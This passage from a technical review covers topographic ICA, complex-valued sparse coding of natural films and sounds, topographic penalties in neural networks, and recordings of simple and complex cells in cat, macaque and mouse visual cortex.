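The exponential splits into one factor per $u_k$, and each factor contains only the local energy around unit $k$. The square roots still mix the $u_k$, so the approximation keeps a single term under each root, $h(i,i)\,u_i$, and drops the others. The dropped terms cannot be negative, which makes the result a lower bound on the true density. What remains is a product of one-dimensional integrals, and the logarithm of each is a function $G$ of one local energy. (The choice of $\phi$ also turns the story round: a large $u_k$ now silences its neighbourhood, and a unit is active only when all the $u_k$ near it are small. Neighbours still share their variance.)

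To test the approximation, they generated artificial data from the model, with 20 components arranged on a ring, and gave the algorithm the correct neighbourhood function. It recovered both the components and their order from several random starts. A neighbourhood narrower than the true one ordered the components only in patches, while a somewhat wider one helped. The approximation therefore works when the data follow the model, but photographs follow it only roughly.

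### What distance on the grid means

Most topographic maps, such as Kohonen's self-organizing map, place similar vectors next to each other, measuring similarity by Euclidean distance or dot product. Neither measure can show which ICA filters are similar, because the filters are orthonormal in the whitened space, so any two have a dot product of zero and are the same distance apart.

Topographic ICA places filters near each other when their energies are correlated, meaning that they tend to respond strongly to the same patches, whatever the signs of the responses. The two filters in a quadrature pair are orthogonal and uncorrelated, but a passing edge activates both, so they belong side by side.

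Every unit on the grid must have neighbours, so units can be close together without having such dependence. Hyvärinen and colleagues also ran the method on magnetic recordings of brain activity, with 20 components arranged on a ring. The components caused by biting were next to each other in almost every run. In the published solution, the heartbeat is also next to the signal of a digital watch that lay a metre from the sensors, but this pairing did not recur consistently when the method started from other values.

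### Maps learned from photographs

The image experiment used 50,000 patches, prepared in the same way as for ISA with 40 groups, so there were again 160 filters. The units lay on a torus, a rectangular grid whose opposite edges join, so that no unit was at a border. Each neighbourhood was a 3-by-3 square of units.

The atoms looked like those of ordinary ICA, but neighbouring atoms on the grid tended to have similar orientations, frequencies and positions, while their phases differed widely. This ordering reduced independence only slightly. A measure of redundancy changed by about 2% relative to ordinary ICA, compared with 50% between ICA and principal component analysis.

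Energy correlations fell with distance on the grid, as the model predicts, but levelled off above zero. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki expect them to fall to zero with much larger patches. Variation in overall contrast between patches would also keep them above zero.

Tests of whether the neighbourhoods behave like complex cells were unsatisfactory on the 160-dimensional maps, probably because there were too few units for the atoms to change smoothly across the grid. The results were positive in a larger model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, 625 units on a 25 by 25 torus and neighbourhoods of 5 by 5. As a grating's phase changed, the local energy usually stayed above half its maximum, whereas the responses of single filters did not. The neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts than single filters and were about as selective for orientation.

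The learned maps resemble the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys, where nearby neurons tend to prefer similar orientations and nearby places in the visual field. In *Activity bubbles and natural image sequences*, Hyvärinen calls the learned topography qualitatively very similar to the cortical one. Pooling may explain the likeness, since a complex cell that sums the energies of simple cells needs shorter connections if those cells are close together. The 2001 paper describes such wiring arguments as quite speculative.

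The likeness to a real cortex is limited, though, because the researcher chooses much of the map's form. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki chose two dimensions for ease of display and a torus to avoid borders, although a real cortex has them. Photographs can explain why filters with correlated energies end up together on such a grid, but not why the grid has that form. The layout also depends on the neighbourhood size. With 3 by 3 units, spatial frequency was an important factor, but with 5 by 5 it had little influence, and orientation and position dominated. A cross of five units gave hardly any order. The model also has only one filter per dimension of the data, so a small set of units must cover every position, orientation and frequency in the patch.

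### Activity bubbles

Topographic ICA ignores the order in which patches arrive, but neurons' activity also persists over time. Hyvärinen combined grouping on the grid with grouping in time to get what he called activity bubbles, which are brief periods of activity in a small region of the grid. A bubble corresponds to a short contour of one orientation and frequency that appears, perhaps moves a little, and disappears.

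The change to the model is small. A bubble detector sums energies over neighbouring units and over neighbouring moments:

$$B_j(t) = \sum_{\tau} \sum_i h(i,j)\, \kappa(t-\tau)\, s_i(\tau)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is a smoothing function, for instance a bell curve. The objective is again a sum of $G(B_j(t))$, now over all units and moments.

Squares are also needed for the time dimension. If two uncorrelated signals have the same variance and the same correlation with their own past, any rotated mixture of them has that variance and correlation too, so a search for the filters with the steadiest linear outputs cannot separate them. Using the persistence of energy instead avoids this problem.

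Sparseness and slowness are rival explanations of complex cells. The bubbles framework is relevant to both because it treats sparseness, topography and persistence as properties of one pattern of activity. But the short paper proposes the model without fitting it to video, and because the framework allows for all three properties, it cannot show which of them the cortex uses.

### Learning the neighbourhoods from data

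All these models fix $h$ in advance. In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen (2002) instead estimated both the filters and the connections between them from video. The resulting units resembled simple cells, with pooling like that of complex cells.

For still images, learning $h$ is difficult because the normalizing constant, which makes the density integrate to one, changes with $h$. Computing it requires integrating over every possible patch. When $h$ is fixed, the constant is the same for all filters and can be ignored. Score matching avoids computing the constant by fitting the slope of the log density with respect to the data. The constant does not depend on the data, so it does not affect this slope.

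Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, used score matching to learn the filters together with a matrix of dependencies $m_{ij}$. Their density is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i m_{ii}|s_i| - \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}|s_i - s_j|\Big).$$

If $m_{ij}$ is zero, components $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others. The larger it is, the more strongly they depend on each other. No grid is needed, although one can be drawn from the matrix afterwards. For fixed filters, the score-matching objective is quadratic in the $m_{ij}$, so standard methods can minimize it.

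Their model also allows linear correlation between components, which most forms of ICA remove by design. In a demonstration with two artificial sources correlated at 0.499, ICA returned components correlated at 0.01, while the new method returned components correlated at 0.472.

This dependence differs from the one in a quadrature pair. The term $|s_i - s_j|$ is small when two coefficients agree in both sign and size. It is zero for an edge with coefficients (0.71, 0.71), but 1.41 for the same edge at another position, where the coefficients are (0.71, −0.71), so the penalty favours some phases over others. It is better suited to quantities that rise and fall together, so Sasaki and colleagues applied it to the outputs of simulated complex cells and to spectrograms of sound.

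### Topographic penalties in artificial networks

Researchers have also arranged units on grids in networks trained for other tasks. According to *Beyond topography* (2025), Jacobs and Jordan did this in 1992, using a penalty on each weight that increased with the distance between the units it connected. Recent versions add a smoothness term to the usual training loss, often to make the network's layout more like the brain's.

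*TopoLM* (2024) describes a language model whose units have positions on a grid. Its loss includes a spatial term that is low when nearby units have highly correlated activations and distant units have less correlated ones. The topographic model performed worse on its language task, with a validation loss of 3.075 compared with 2.966 for the same model without the spatial term. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) extends the idea to a single sheet of units shared by the vision, audio and language parts of one network.

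Another family of penalties acts on weights. *TopoNets* (2025) arranges a layer's output units in a sheet, with each unit's incoming weights stacked at its position. The loss falls as the sheet becomes more similar to a blurred copy of itself. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) applies this loss to 16 layers of an audio network.

These penalties use a grid, as topographic ICA does, but they reward linear similarity. A quadrature pair has uncorrelated outputs and orthogonal weights, so a loss based on correlation doesn't favor placing its two units together, and a loss based on weights pushes them apart. The same is true of the two signed coordinates of a circle of months in a language model. Topographic ICA would bring them together if the circle is absent from most inputs and its amplitude varies. The difference between the methods is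 smaller for units that cannot take negative values, because such units already tend to be linearly correlated when they are active at the same time.

Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether topographic networks are easier to interpret. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the weight differences between adjacent units. For each of 20 image classes, they took the 16 units that the class activated most and copied those activations into the network while it processed an image of another class. This changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units in the network trained without the penalty, and 2.79 times as much in the one trained with a strong penalty.

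They attribute the gain to spatial clusters, but their measurements make that doubtful. They chose the units by activation, without regard to position, and the strong penalty brought these units only 6% closer together on the grid. A weaker penalty raised the ratio to 2.27 with no significant change in distance. Individual units became no more selective for single classes.

Ranka and colleagues also fitted sparse autoencoders to the trained networks and report 11% fewer active latents under the strong penalty. This result is weak because the network was also less accurate, and accuracy alone accounted for much of the variation in the count. Besides, the paper describes an autoencoder limited to 32 active latents but reports averages above 1,000.

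In that experiment the grid was in the classifier, and the autoencoder was ordinary. No SAE with a topographic penalty on its own latents seems to have appeared by October 2026, although one may exist under another name. Its loss would be easy to write down. With atoms of fixed length, the sum of neighbourhood norms could replace the L1 penalty, and the reconstruction error would replace the orthonormality constraint, so the dictionary could be overcomplete. Latents that cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, would still need several atoms to cover a full circle.

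The closest existing method looks for the groups after training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses how often atoms are active together, or in smooth succession, to find those that jointly represent one curve or surface. But raw co-activation is ambiguous. Atoms may be active together because they describe the same feature or because two separate concepts often occur in the same text, and an atom that is active on nearly every input will seem related to all the others. A topographic penalty would face the same ambiguity, since shared variance can put two unrelated features side by side as easily as two parts of the same feature.

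## How does complex-valued sparse coding separate what is present from where it is?

In independent subspace analysis (ISA) and topographic ICA, the useful output of a group is its norm, which gives the strength of a feature. The individual coefficients also contain the position of an edge, but no later part of either model uses it. In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies* (2008), Cadieu and Olshausen proposed a model that keeps both strength and position. It describes each group of exactly two atoms by an amplitude and a phase. They trained it on films and found that changes in phase describe motion.

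### A pair of atoms in polar form

A complex number holds two real numbers, which one can read either as coordinates or as a length and an angle. In this model both the atoms and their coefficients are complex. Atom $i$ has a real part $b_i^R$ and an imaginary part $b_i^I$, and each part is an ordinary small image pattern. Its coefficient is $z_i = A_i e^{jp_i}$, where $A_i$ is the amplitude, $p_i$ is the phase and $j$ is the square root of −1. To get the atom's contribution to the image, the model multiplies the atom by $z_i^*$, which has the same length as $z_i$ and the opposite angle, and keeps the real part of the product:

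$$\mathrm{Re}\{z_i^* b_i\} = A_i\left(\cos p_i\, b_i^R + \sin p_i\, b_i^I\right).$$

The image at time $t$ is the sum of these contributions plus a little noise. If $u_i = A_i \cos p_i$ and $v_i = A_i \sin p_i$, each contribution becomes $u_i b_i^R + v_i b_i^I$. As Olshausen and colleagues point out, a dictionary of $M$ complex atoms is therefore equivalent to one of $2M$ real atoms, so both can represent exactly the same images. The complex notation only shows which real atoms belong together. The amplitude, $A_i = \sqrt{u_i^2 + v_i^2}$, is the group norm of the coefficient pair $(u_i, v_i)$.

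Młynarski (2013), in *Sparse, complex-valued representations of natural sounds*, notes that the model is equivalent to ISA with groups of two when there is no noise and the number of real atoms equals the number of data dimensions. Unlike ISA, it also works with an overcomplete dictionary, because it finds the coefficients by search, as ordinary sparse coding does.

Just as the filters within an ISA group can be rotated freely, the zero point of each atom's phase can be chosen freely. Adding 30 degrees to every phase of one atom, and rotating its two patterns to match, leaves all the images unchanged. A phase of 45 degrees is therefore meaningful only relative to the chosen zero, whereas a change of 45 degrees between two frames doesn't depend on that choice, because the zero cancels in the difference.

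### The energy function

Fitting the model means minimizing an energy function, which is a total cost and has nothing to do with the summed squares of the energy model:

$$E = \sum_{x,y,t}\Big[I(x,y,t) - \hat I(x,y,t)\Big]^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i,t} A_i(t) + \lambda_t \sum_{i,t}\big[A_i(t) - A_i(t-1)\big]^2.$$

Here $\hat I$ is the reconstruction, the sum of the atoms' contributions. The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the film. The term with $\lambda_s$ is the group penalty for groups of two, and it makes most amplitudes zero. The new term, with $\lambda_t$, penalizes changes in each amplitude from one frame to the next, so a feature that is present tends to stay present.

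The phase appears only in the squared error and has no penalty of its own, so it can take whatever value and change at whatever speed best fits the film. Leaving it free also gives each pair the circular distribution that Zetzsche and colleagues had found in photographs. Cadieu and Olshausen took the smoothness of the amplitudes from Hyvärinen's work on activity bubbles, where a coefficient behaves like a slowly changing envelope multiplied by a faster signal.

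A moving wave shows why the smoothness penalty applies only to the amplitude. If an atom has a wavelength of 8 pixels and a wave of contrast 1 moves across the atom's stripes at 1 pixel per frame, the phase advances by 45 degrees per frame, because one pixel is an eighth of a cycle.

| Frame | Distance moved | Phase | $u = A\cos p$ | $v = A\sin p$ | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 pixels | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
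| 1 | 1 pixel | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 pixels | 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 pixels | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4 pixels | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The amplitude never changes, so the smoothness penalty is zero. The same penalty applied to $u$ and $v$ separately would be 0.59 per frame, which would discourage the model from representing motion at all.

In general, the speed across the stripes is the wavelength times the phase change per frame, divided by 360 degrees. But a phase change is only defined up to whole turns. If the wave moved 5 pixels per frame, its phase would advance by 225 degrees, which looks the same as moving back by 135 degrees, or 3 pixels. For an atom of this wavelength, the phase change therefore determines the movement only if it is less than 4 pixels per frame.

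### Inference and learning

For a given film and dictionary, the algorithm finds the amplitudes and phases by gradient descent. Write $R$ for the residual, the part of a frame that the current reconstruction leaves unexplained. Apart from constants and the costs on amplitude, the two updates are

$$\Delta A_i \propto \sum_{x,y} R\left(\cos p_i\, b_i^R + \sin p_i\, b_i^I\right), \qquad \Delta p_i \propto A_i \sum_{x,y} R\left(\cos p_i\, b_i^I - \sin p_i\, b_i^R\right).$$

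The bracket in the amplitude update is the atom at its current phase. If the residual resembles it, the feature is stronger than estimated, and the amplitude rises. The two costs counter this rise, one by pushing the amplitude towards zero by a constant amount and the other by pulling it towards the amplitudes in neighbouring frames. The bracket in the phase update is the same atom shifted forward by 90 degrees. If the residual resembles this shifted atom, the true phase is further ahead. The phase update is also multiplied by the amplitude, so the phase changes slowly when the feature is weak and stays fixed when the amplitude is zero, where phase has no meaning.

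All the atoms share one residual, so they compete. Once one atom has accounted for an edge, little of that edge is left in the residual for its neighbours to fit.

After inference, the algorithm updates the atoms. It weights each frame's residual by $A_i \cos p_i$, sums over frames, and adds a small multiple of the result to $b_i^R$. It updates $b_i^I$ in the same way, using $A_i \sin p_i$ as the weight. It then rescales the atoms to unit length and repeats the procedure with new film until the dictionary converges.

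### What the first layer learns from films

Cadieu and Olshausen used nature documentaries filmed in grassland along rivers and streams. The footage contains moving animals, camera movement and objects that pass in front of one another. They whitened each frame but left the temporal structure alone, since the model was supposed to learn it. The dictionary had 400 complex atoms for patches of 20 by 20 pixels, which amounts to 800 real patterns for 400 pixels. The atoms started from random values.

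The patterns became striped and localized, much like those of ordinary sparse coding, and they covered position and spatial frequency evenly. Within an atom, the real and imaginary parts had the same orientation, frequency and position, but their stripes were roughly a quarter of a cycle apart. Olshausen and colleagues describe the two parts as a Hilbert pair, a quadrature pair in which every frequency in one pattern is shifted by 90 degrees in the other, so that cosines become sines. They checked this by taking the Fourier transform of each complex atom. A wave under a window, $G(x,y)(\cos kx + j \sin kx)$, has its energy around $+k$ and almost none around $-k$, and the learned atoms had similarly one-sided spectra.

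Quadrature pairs appear because they reduce both the smoothness and sparseness penalties in the energy function. The function does not specify such pairs, and the model does not require the two parts to be orthogonal, a constraint that in ISA is enough to put otherwise identical filters about 90 degrees apart. Suppose the two patterns were only 60 degrees apart. As a wave of constant contrast moved past, the amplitude needed to reproduce it would swing between 0.82 and 1.41 times the contrast, twice per cycle, and the smoothness term would penalize the swings. The sparseness term would also be higher, because the amplitude averaged over all phases would be about 14% larger than for a quadrature pair.

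If the sparseness term already favours quadrature, the model should not need films to learn it, and two later results support this. Młynarski trained complex atoms on still images with no penalty on change and obtained quadrature pairs, although the algorithm made the two parts of each atom orthogonal. *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant* (Chuang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports approximate quadrature pairs from natural images without motion cues. The smoothness term matters more for the code itself. On film, the amplitudes were sparse but lasted for many frames, while the coefficients $u$ and $v$ rose and fell with nearly every frame. When a feature moved steadily, its phase changed linearly with time for as long as the amplitude was large.

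The complex dictionaries were less varied than the real-valued ones that Olshausen and colleagues trained on still images. At ten times overcomplete, with 1% of the coefficients active, the real-valued dictionaries contained round blobs, long ridges and gratings. Complex dictionaries up to four times overcomplete contained only the usual striped patterns. Olshausen and colleagues suggest that blobs and ridges may not give smooth descriptions of moving images, but the comparison can't settle this, because the dictionaries also differed in size and training data. Blobs may be missing simply because a single phase describes movement along only one direction, and a round spot can move in two.

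### Motion from changes in phase

A first-layer atom detects motion only at its own place, orientation and scale. It also can't detect movement along its stripes, a limitation known as the aperture problem. If the wave in the table moved at 1 pixel per frame, but in a direction 60 degrees away from straight across the stripes, its phase would advance by 22.5 degrees per frame, the same as if it moved straight across at half the speed. Recovering the real motion requires several atoms with different orientations.

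The second layer of the 2008 model combines them. Write $\dot p_i(t)$ for the change in phase of atom $i$ since the previous frame. The model assumes that

$$\dot p_i(t) = \sum_k D_{ik}\, w_k(t) + \nu_i(t),$$

where $w_k$ is the activity of second-layer unit $k$, the weight $D_{ik}$ specifies how strongly that unit turns the phase of atom $i$, and $\nu_i$ is noise. This is sparse coding again, with phase changes in place of pixels and patterns of phase change in place of image atoms.

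It works with a plain weighted sum because motion is additive in phase. When a patch moves 1 pixel to the right, an atom with vertical stripes and a wavelength of 16 pixels turns by 22.5 degrees, one with a wavelength of 8 by 45 degrees, and one with a wavelength of 4 by 90 degrees. Atoms with horizontal stripes don't turn. Doubling the speed doubles all of these numbers, and none of them depends on what the patch shows. One unit with fixed weights can therefore represent movement to the right for any image. In the coefficients themselves the same movement reads

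$$u_i(t) = u_i(t-1)\cos \dot p_i - v_i(t-1)\sin \dot p_i,$$

which multiplies the motion by the content of the previous frame. A linear model of these coefficients would have to learn movement to the right separately for each image pattern.

The cost for the second layer is

$$-\kappa \sum_{t}\sum_{i:\,A_i(t)>0} \cos\Big(\dot p_i(t) - \sum_k D_{ik} w_k(t)\Big) + \beta \sum_{k,t} \log\Big(1 + \frac{w_k(t)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

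The cosine measures the mismatch between the actual and predicted phase changes, ignoring whole turns, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. Atoms with zero amplitude drop out because they have no phase. The logarithm keeps most second-layer units inactive.

Cadieu and Olshausen trained the first layer alone, then 100 second-layer units on its phases, and finally both layers together, which changed the first layer little. Some of the second-layer units learned to move the whole patch in one direction. Their weights give each atom a turning rate proportional to its spatial frequency along that direction, as the arithmetic above requires. Other units moved only part of the patch. One stretched or squeezed it horizontally, and another warped its upper part in a way resembling a local rotation. To show that these effects did not depend on content, Cadieu and Olshausen switched on single units for four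 different starting patches, and each unit produced a similar motion in all four.

They identified these motions by looking at the weights and the animations, and said they were still looking for ways to quantify the types. A few units were hard to describe, and others seemed to come from movements too fast for the frame rate, which are ambiguous in the same way as the 5-pixel example above.

When both layers run together, the second also influences the first by adding terms to its phase updates. These terms pull each phase change towards the prediction from $w$, so evidence from the whole patch can correct an atom's phase when the evidence for that atom alone is noisy or ambiguous. In the examples that Olshausen and colleagues plot, the phases advance much more regularly with the second layer than without it.

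### Contours and textures from amplitudes

The 2008 model did not learn from patterns among the amplitudes. The code Cadieu released for the 2012 extension learns one set of second-layer components for phase changes and another for amplitudes, both on top of the same dictionary. The phase components learned from nature films again represented translations, at several scales and in several directions, along with more complex deformations. The amplitude components represented extended contours, edges at multiple scales, textures and boundaries between textures.

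Polar form helps with shape for much the same reason as with motion. When a long edge crosses the regions of three atoms, a small sideways shift changes all three phases. The signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ therefore vary from one image to the next, and the products of coefficients from different atoms average to nearly zero. The three amplitudes, however, are large together in every image of the edge. A linear model can learn this pattern from the amplitudes, but it would find almost no correlation in the signed coefficients.

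A long edge also makes the phases of the atoms it crosses depend on one another, which ISA cannot express. In the thesis *Probabilistic Models of Phase Variables for Visual Representation and Neural Dynamics*, Cadieu looked for this dependence in the phases of pairs of filters applied to natural images and found that pairwise relations did not explain the long-range alignment of edges. This may be because different contours produce different phase relations between the same two filters, and these relations largely cancel when averaged over all images. The thesis then develops a model in which the phase relations depend on additional hidden variables, and this model can generate long, continuous edges. *Modeling Image Structure with Factorized Phase-Coupled Boltzmann Machines* (2010) uses a similar idea. One set of hidden units describes which amplitudes are large together, and another selects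 among several patterns of coupling between phases.

### Sounds and the meaning of phase

With photographs and films, the angle within each learned pair nearly always corresponds to position. Młynarski tested whether this also holds for sound, using recordings of people telling a story in 27 languages. The training data were 50,000 intervals of 16 milliseconds, each with 128 samples. An atom is a short waveform, and it is called phase-invariant if changing its phase shifts the waveform in time by less than one period.

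Few atoms were phase-invariant, 11% in a complete dictionary and 21% in one that was twice overcomplete. In the largest class, the two parts of an atom had their strongest frequencies more than 100 Hz apart, so changing the atom's phase changes the waveform's pitch. (A 16-millisecond interval can only separate frequencies at least about 62.5 Hz apart, so this threshold is fairly strict, and the percentages depend on it.) In many atoms, the ratio of the two frequencies was close to a multiple of one half. Voiced speech contains a fundamental frequency and its multiples, which get louder and softer together. A group penalty favors pairs that share an amplitude, such as two harmonics of one voice.

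Młynarski then added two penalty terms that favour atoms whose complex waveforms have a smooth envelope and an angle that keeps moving in one direction. With these terms, 67% of the atoms in the complete dictionary and 73% in the overcomplete one were phase-invariant. When training continued from such a dictionary without the penalty terms, the added structure disappeared within 30,000 steps. The pairs of unlike frequencies were therefore not due to the starting point of training.

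All four dictionaries removed noise from speech about equally well, but the phase-invariant ones needed slightly more bits per coefficient, which suggests that the unconstrained ones fit the statistics of speech a little better. A researcher who needs timing, for instance to locate a sound in space, could use a phase-invariant dictionary despite the extra bits.

The experiment used separate short intervals, so it had no counterpart to the $\lambda_t$ term, which compares amplitudes in successive frames. A steady tone keeps its amplitude while its phase advances, so training on continuous sound with such a term might favour phase-invariant pairs without any constraint on the atoms' shape. Still, the result shows that complex atoms can fit the data well without their angles having a useful meaning. Olshausen and colleagues had allowed for this when they wrote that a phase shift could represent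 any transformation between the two parts of an atom.

### Factorization by recurrent inference

Olshausen's group returned to the model in 2025 with a version by Chuang and colleagues. Each unit represents a complex cell with two sub-units, each with its own image pattern. The units influence one another repeatedly until their amplitudes and phases settle, a process called recurrent inference. The standard complex-cell model has no such interaction and discards the phase.

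They report that the units respond steadily across phases yet are more selective than those in the standard model. Competition for the residual would produce this. Suppose the second of two atoms matches 80% of the first, and the image consists of the first atom alone, at contrast 1. The energy model computes each response separately, so the second cell's group norm is 0.8. Under sparse inference, the first atom accounts for the image except for a small remainder left by the penalty. The second atom matches that remainder too poorly for the better fit to outweigh its own penalty, so its amplitude is exactly zero.

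Some of the learned pairs described transformations other than a local shift, which almost never happened with ISA. The phases of different units also depended on one another, so a later stage could learn from those dependencies. The work is a conference abstract and gives no figures for how common the unusual pairs were or how much selectivity increased.

Chuang and Olshausen (2025), in *A model of V1 complex cells based on factorizing amplitude and phase*, adapt the 2012 model for the same purpose. They describe local deformations of an image as coordinated phase shifts and propose using the amplitudes and phases as inputs to models of V2, the next visual area in the cortex. Yun (2025), in *Predictive and Invariant Representations via Motion and Form Factorization in Natural Scenes*, represents form and motion with separate variables from the start and multiplies them together. After training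 on natural videos, some of the model's units respond like complex cells and together represent an object stably over time, while others encode motion regardless of the object. The model then predicts the next frame by applying the current motion to the current form.

All the complex-valued models fix the size of a group at two before training starts. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, criticize group and topographic penalties as rigid and specified by hand. Their alternative keeps an L1 penalty on real coefficients $s$ and adds a term $\tfrac{1}{2}s^T M s$, where the matrix $M$ contains a learned interaction for every pair of atoms. They trained the model to remove noise from images. It learned to let atoms along a common line support each other, and it restored contours in very noisy images much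 better than standard sparse coding did. But its coefficients cannot be negative, and no two of them form a fixed pair. When an edge moves, activity passes from some atoms to others, and no single phase measures how far the edge has moved.

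## Do real complex cells support these models?

Treating these models as accounts of the brain means claiming both that the learned groups respond as complex cells do and that the cortex contains such cells because they provide a sparse code for natural images. Hurri (2003) makes the same distinction in *Computational Models Relating Properties of Visual Neurons to Natural Stimulus Statistics*, noting that researchers know a great deal about how certain visual neurons respond, but that why they respond that way is a deeper question. Recordings can test the first claim directly, but they can help test the second only where a rival principle predicts different cells.

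### How spike-triggered covariance counts dimensions

Experimenters record a neuron's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends, and must infer its filters from them. The older way to do this is to show random patterns and average those that came just before a spike. This works for a simple cell but fails for an ideal complex cell, because a light bar and a dark bar in the same place drive the cell equally and cancel in the average.

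Spike-triggered covariance measures the spread of those patterns as well as their average. Take an energy-model cell that fires at a rate proportional to $s_1^2 + s_2^2$, and show it Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. Among the patterns that precede spikes, $s_1$ still averages zero, but its variance is

$$\frac{E[s_1^2(s_1^2+s_2^2)]}{E[s_1^2+s_2^2]} = \frac{3+1}{2} = 2.$$

The variance doubles in every direction within the plane of the two filters and stays at 1 outside it. Subtracting the covariance matrix of all the patterns from that of the patterns before spikes therefore leaves a matrix with two nonzero eigenvalues. Rajan and Bialek give the general rule that, with Gaussian stimuli, a cell whose firing depends on $K$ linear projections produces exactly $K$ nonzero eigenvalues. The analysis also detects suppressive filters. If a large output of some filter silences the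 cell, mostly small outputs precede spikes, and the variance in that direction falls below 1.

In a real recording, every eigenvalue varies a little by chance, so experimenters count only those that differ from expectation by more than chance would explain. The method finds a subspace, not a particular set of filters, because any invertible mixture of the filters describes the cell equally well. In independent subspace analysis (ISA), the filters within each group can be mixed in a similar way. A fair comparison between cell and model therefore uses the subspace and its dimension, not the exact phases of the filters.

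### What the recordings found

In cats, the number of filters per cell closely matched the energy model. Touryan, Lau and Dan (2002), in *Isolation of Relevant Visual Features from Random Stimuli for Cortical Complex Cells*, found two excitatory filters for most cells and no suppressive ones. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, which used natural images instead of random ones, reports two significant dimensions in 17 of 26 complex cells and one in the other nine. A pair of Gabor patches about 90 degrees apart in phase described the two dimensions well.

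In *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005) found more filters per cell in macaque monkeys. They recorded from 18 simple and 41 complex cells while flickering black and white bars at each cell's preferred orientation. Many complex cells had more than two excitatory filters. One typical complex cell had seven excitatory filters, seven suppressive filters and a weak spike-triggered average. Every simple cell had one to three excitatory filters in addition to its spike-triggered average. Suppressive filters appeared in 41 of the 59 cells.

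The difference between the two species may come largely from the amount of data. Rust and colleagues show that the number of significant filters depends on the number of spikes analyzed, and they collected about 55,000 per cell on average, more than the cat study did. They treat their filter counts as lower bounds. To check that the weaker filters mattered, they played some of them back to the cells as short films. The energy model predicted that the film of one complex cell's sixth excitatory filter would barely drive the cell, but it responded strongly.

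Whether a group of two or four filters is too small depends largely on what the extra dimensions represent. For one complex cell with six excitatory filters, the first two had weights of 1 and 0.98 in the sum of squares, as a quadrature pair should, while the other four had weights between 0.45 and 0.74. The strong pair covered the middle of the cell's region and the weaker filters covered its edges. Rust and colleagues then simulated a cell that summed five quadrature pairs at slightly different positions, and the analysis returned filters very similar to those of the recorded cell. On this interpretation, the cell still detects one feature, but over a wider region than a single pair can cover. The ISA groups of four partly fit this interpretation, since their members differ slightly in position as well as phase.

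*Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* supports the same interpretation by estimating the subunits directly. It found eight for a complex cell and four for a simple cell, all roughly shifted copies of one another. *Excitatory and suppressive receptive field subunits in awake monkey primary visual cortex* reports up to nine subunits per cell, with one or two excitatory subunits dominating. The weaker excitatory subunits have similar orientations and frequencies but cover more space, and they make the response more tolerant of small changes in orientation, position and frequency.

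A cell can have many filters without responding to a complicated feature. Rajan and Bialek describe a model auditory neuron that responds to the power in one frequency band. If it averages that power over a time much longer than its filter lasts, describing its response takes many dimensions, but they are delayed copies of one filter. Rust and colleagues almost never saw delayed copies in their cells, so averaging over time does not explain the cells' extra filters. But their stimuli were films with one spatial dimension, whereas the ISA groups describe still images with two, so the two counts are only roughly comparable.

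*A Structured Model of Video Reproduces Primary Visual Cortical Organisation* describes a model that learns the number of dimensions for each feature from video. It starts with six per feature and removes those that the video does not support. Most features kept between two and four. An equivalent of the covariance analysis, applied to the model's units, gave a distribution of dimensions comparable to those measured in real cells. The measured distributions peaked sharply at two in anaesthetised cats and were wider in awake macaques. This is better evidence than a match with ISA, where the researcher sets the group size beforehand.

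The recordings also support squaring, which ISA assumes. When Rust and colleagues plotted firing rate against the outputs of two excitatory filters from the covariance analysis, the contours of equal firing were ellipses, as a weighted sum of squares predicts. A group norm weights every filter equally, so its contours are circles, which is nearly right for the dominant pair of filters but wrong for the full set.

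ISA has no counterpart to suppression. In the cells that had suppressive filters, strong suppression cut the response to the best excitatory stimulus by 63% on average. In direction-selective cells, most of these filters preferred motion opposite to the cell's preferred direction. The awake-monkey study found suppressive subunits tuned 45 to 90 degrees away from the excitatory ones, which bars at a single orientation could not have revealed. ISA computes each group's norm without input from the other groups, so it can represent neither effect. Complex-valued sparse coding does include competition between atoms, but the shape of the learned atoms cannot show whether that competition has the right tuning.

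### Two classes or a continuum?

ISA has one layer of filters, interpreted as simple cells, and one layer of group norms, interpreted as complex cells. This interpretation assumes that the cortex has two kinds of cell. In support of this, the two kinds tend to occur in different layers of the cortex, and physiologists have thought that they receive different inputs. Their responses to a drifting grating can also be very different. On a measure of how much the firing rises and falls as the stripes pass, Rust and colleagues' example simple cell scored 1.51 and their example complex cell scored 0.1.

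The extra filters in simple cells weaken the case for treating simple and complex cells as separate classes. These filters respond to both signs of contrast, as a complex cell's filters do. The same model, a signed filter plus some squared ones, therefore describes every cell in the sample, and the relative weights determine how "simple" the cell is. Cells with balanced weights fall between simple and complex. Rust and colleagues consider this consistent with a continuum, which several earlier studies had proposed.

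Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, measured invariance without assuming its form in advance. They trained a neural network to predict the responses of mouse neurons to natural images. For each neuron, they then used the network to synthesize 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while each kept the predicted response at 85% or more of its maximum. The variety among the 20 images measures the neuron's invariance. For a simulated simple cell, the images are nearly identical, and for a simulated complex cell, they are Gabor patches with different phases.

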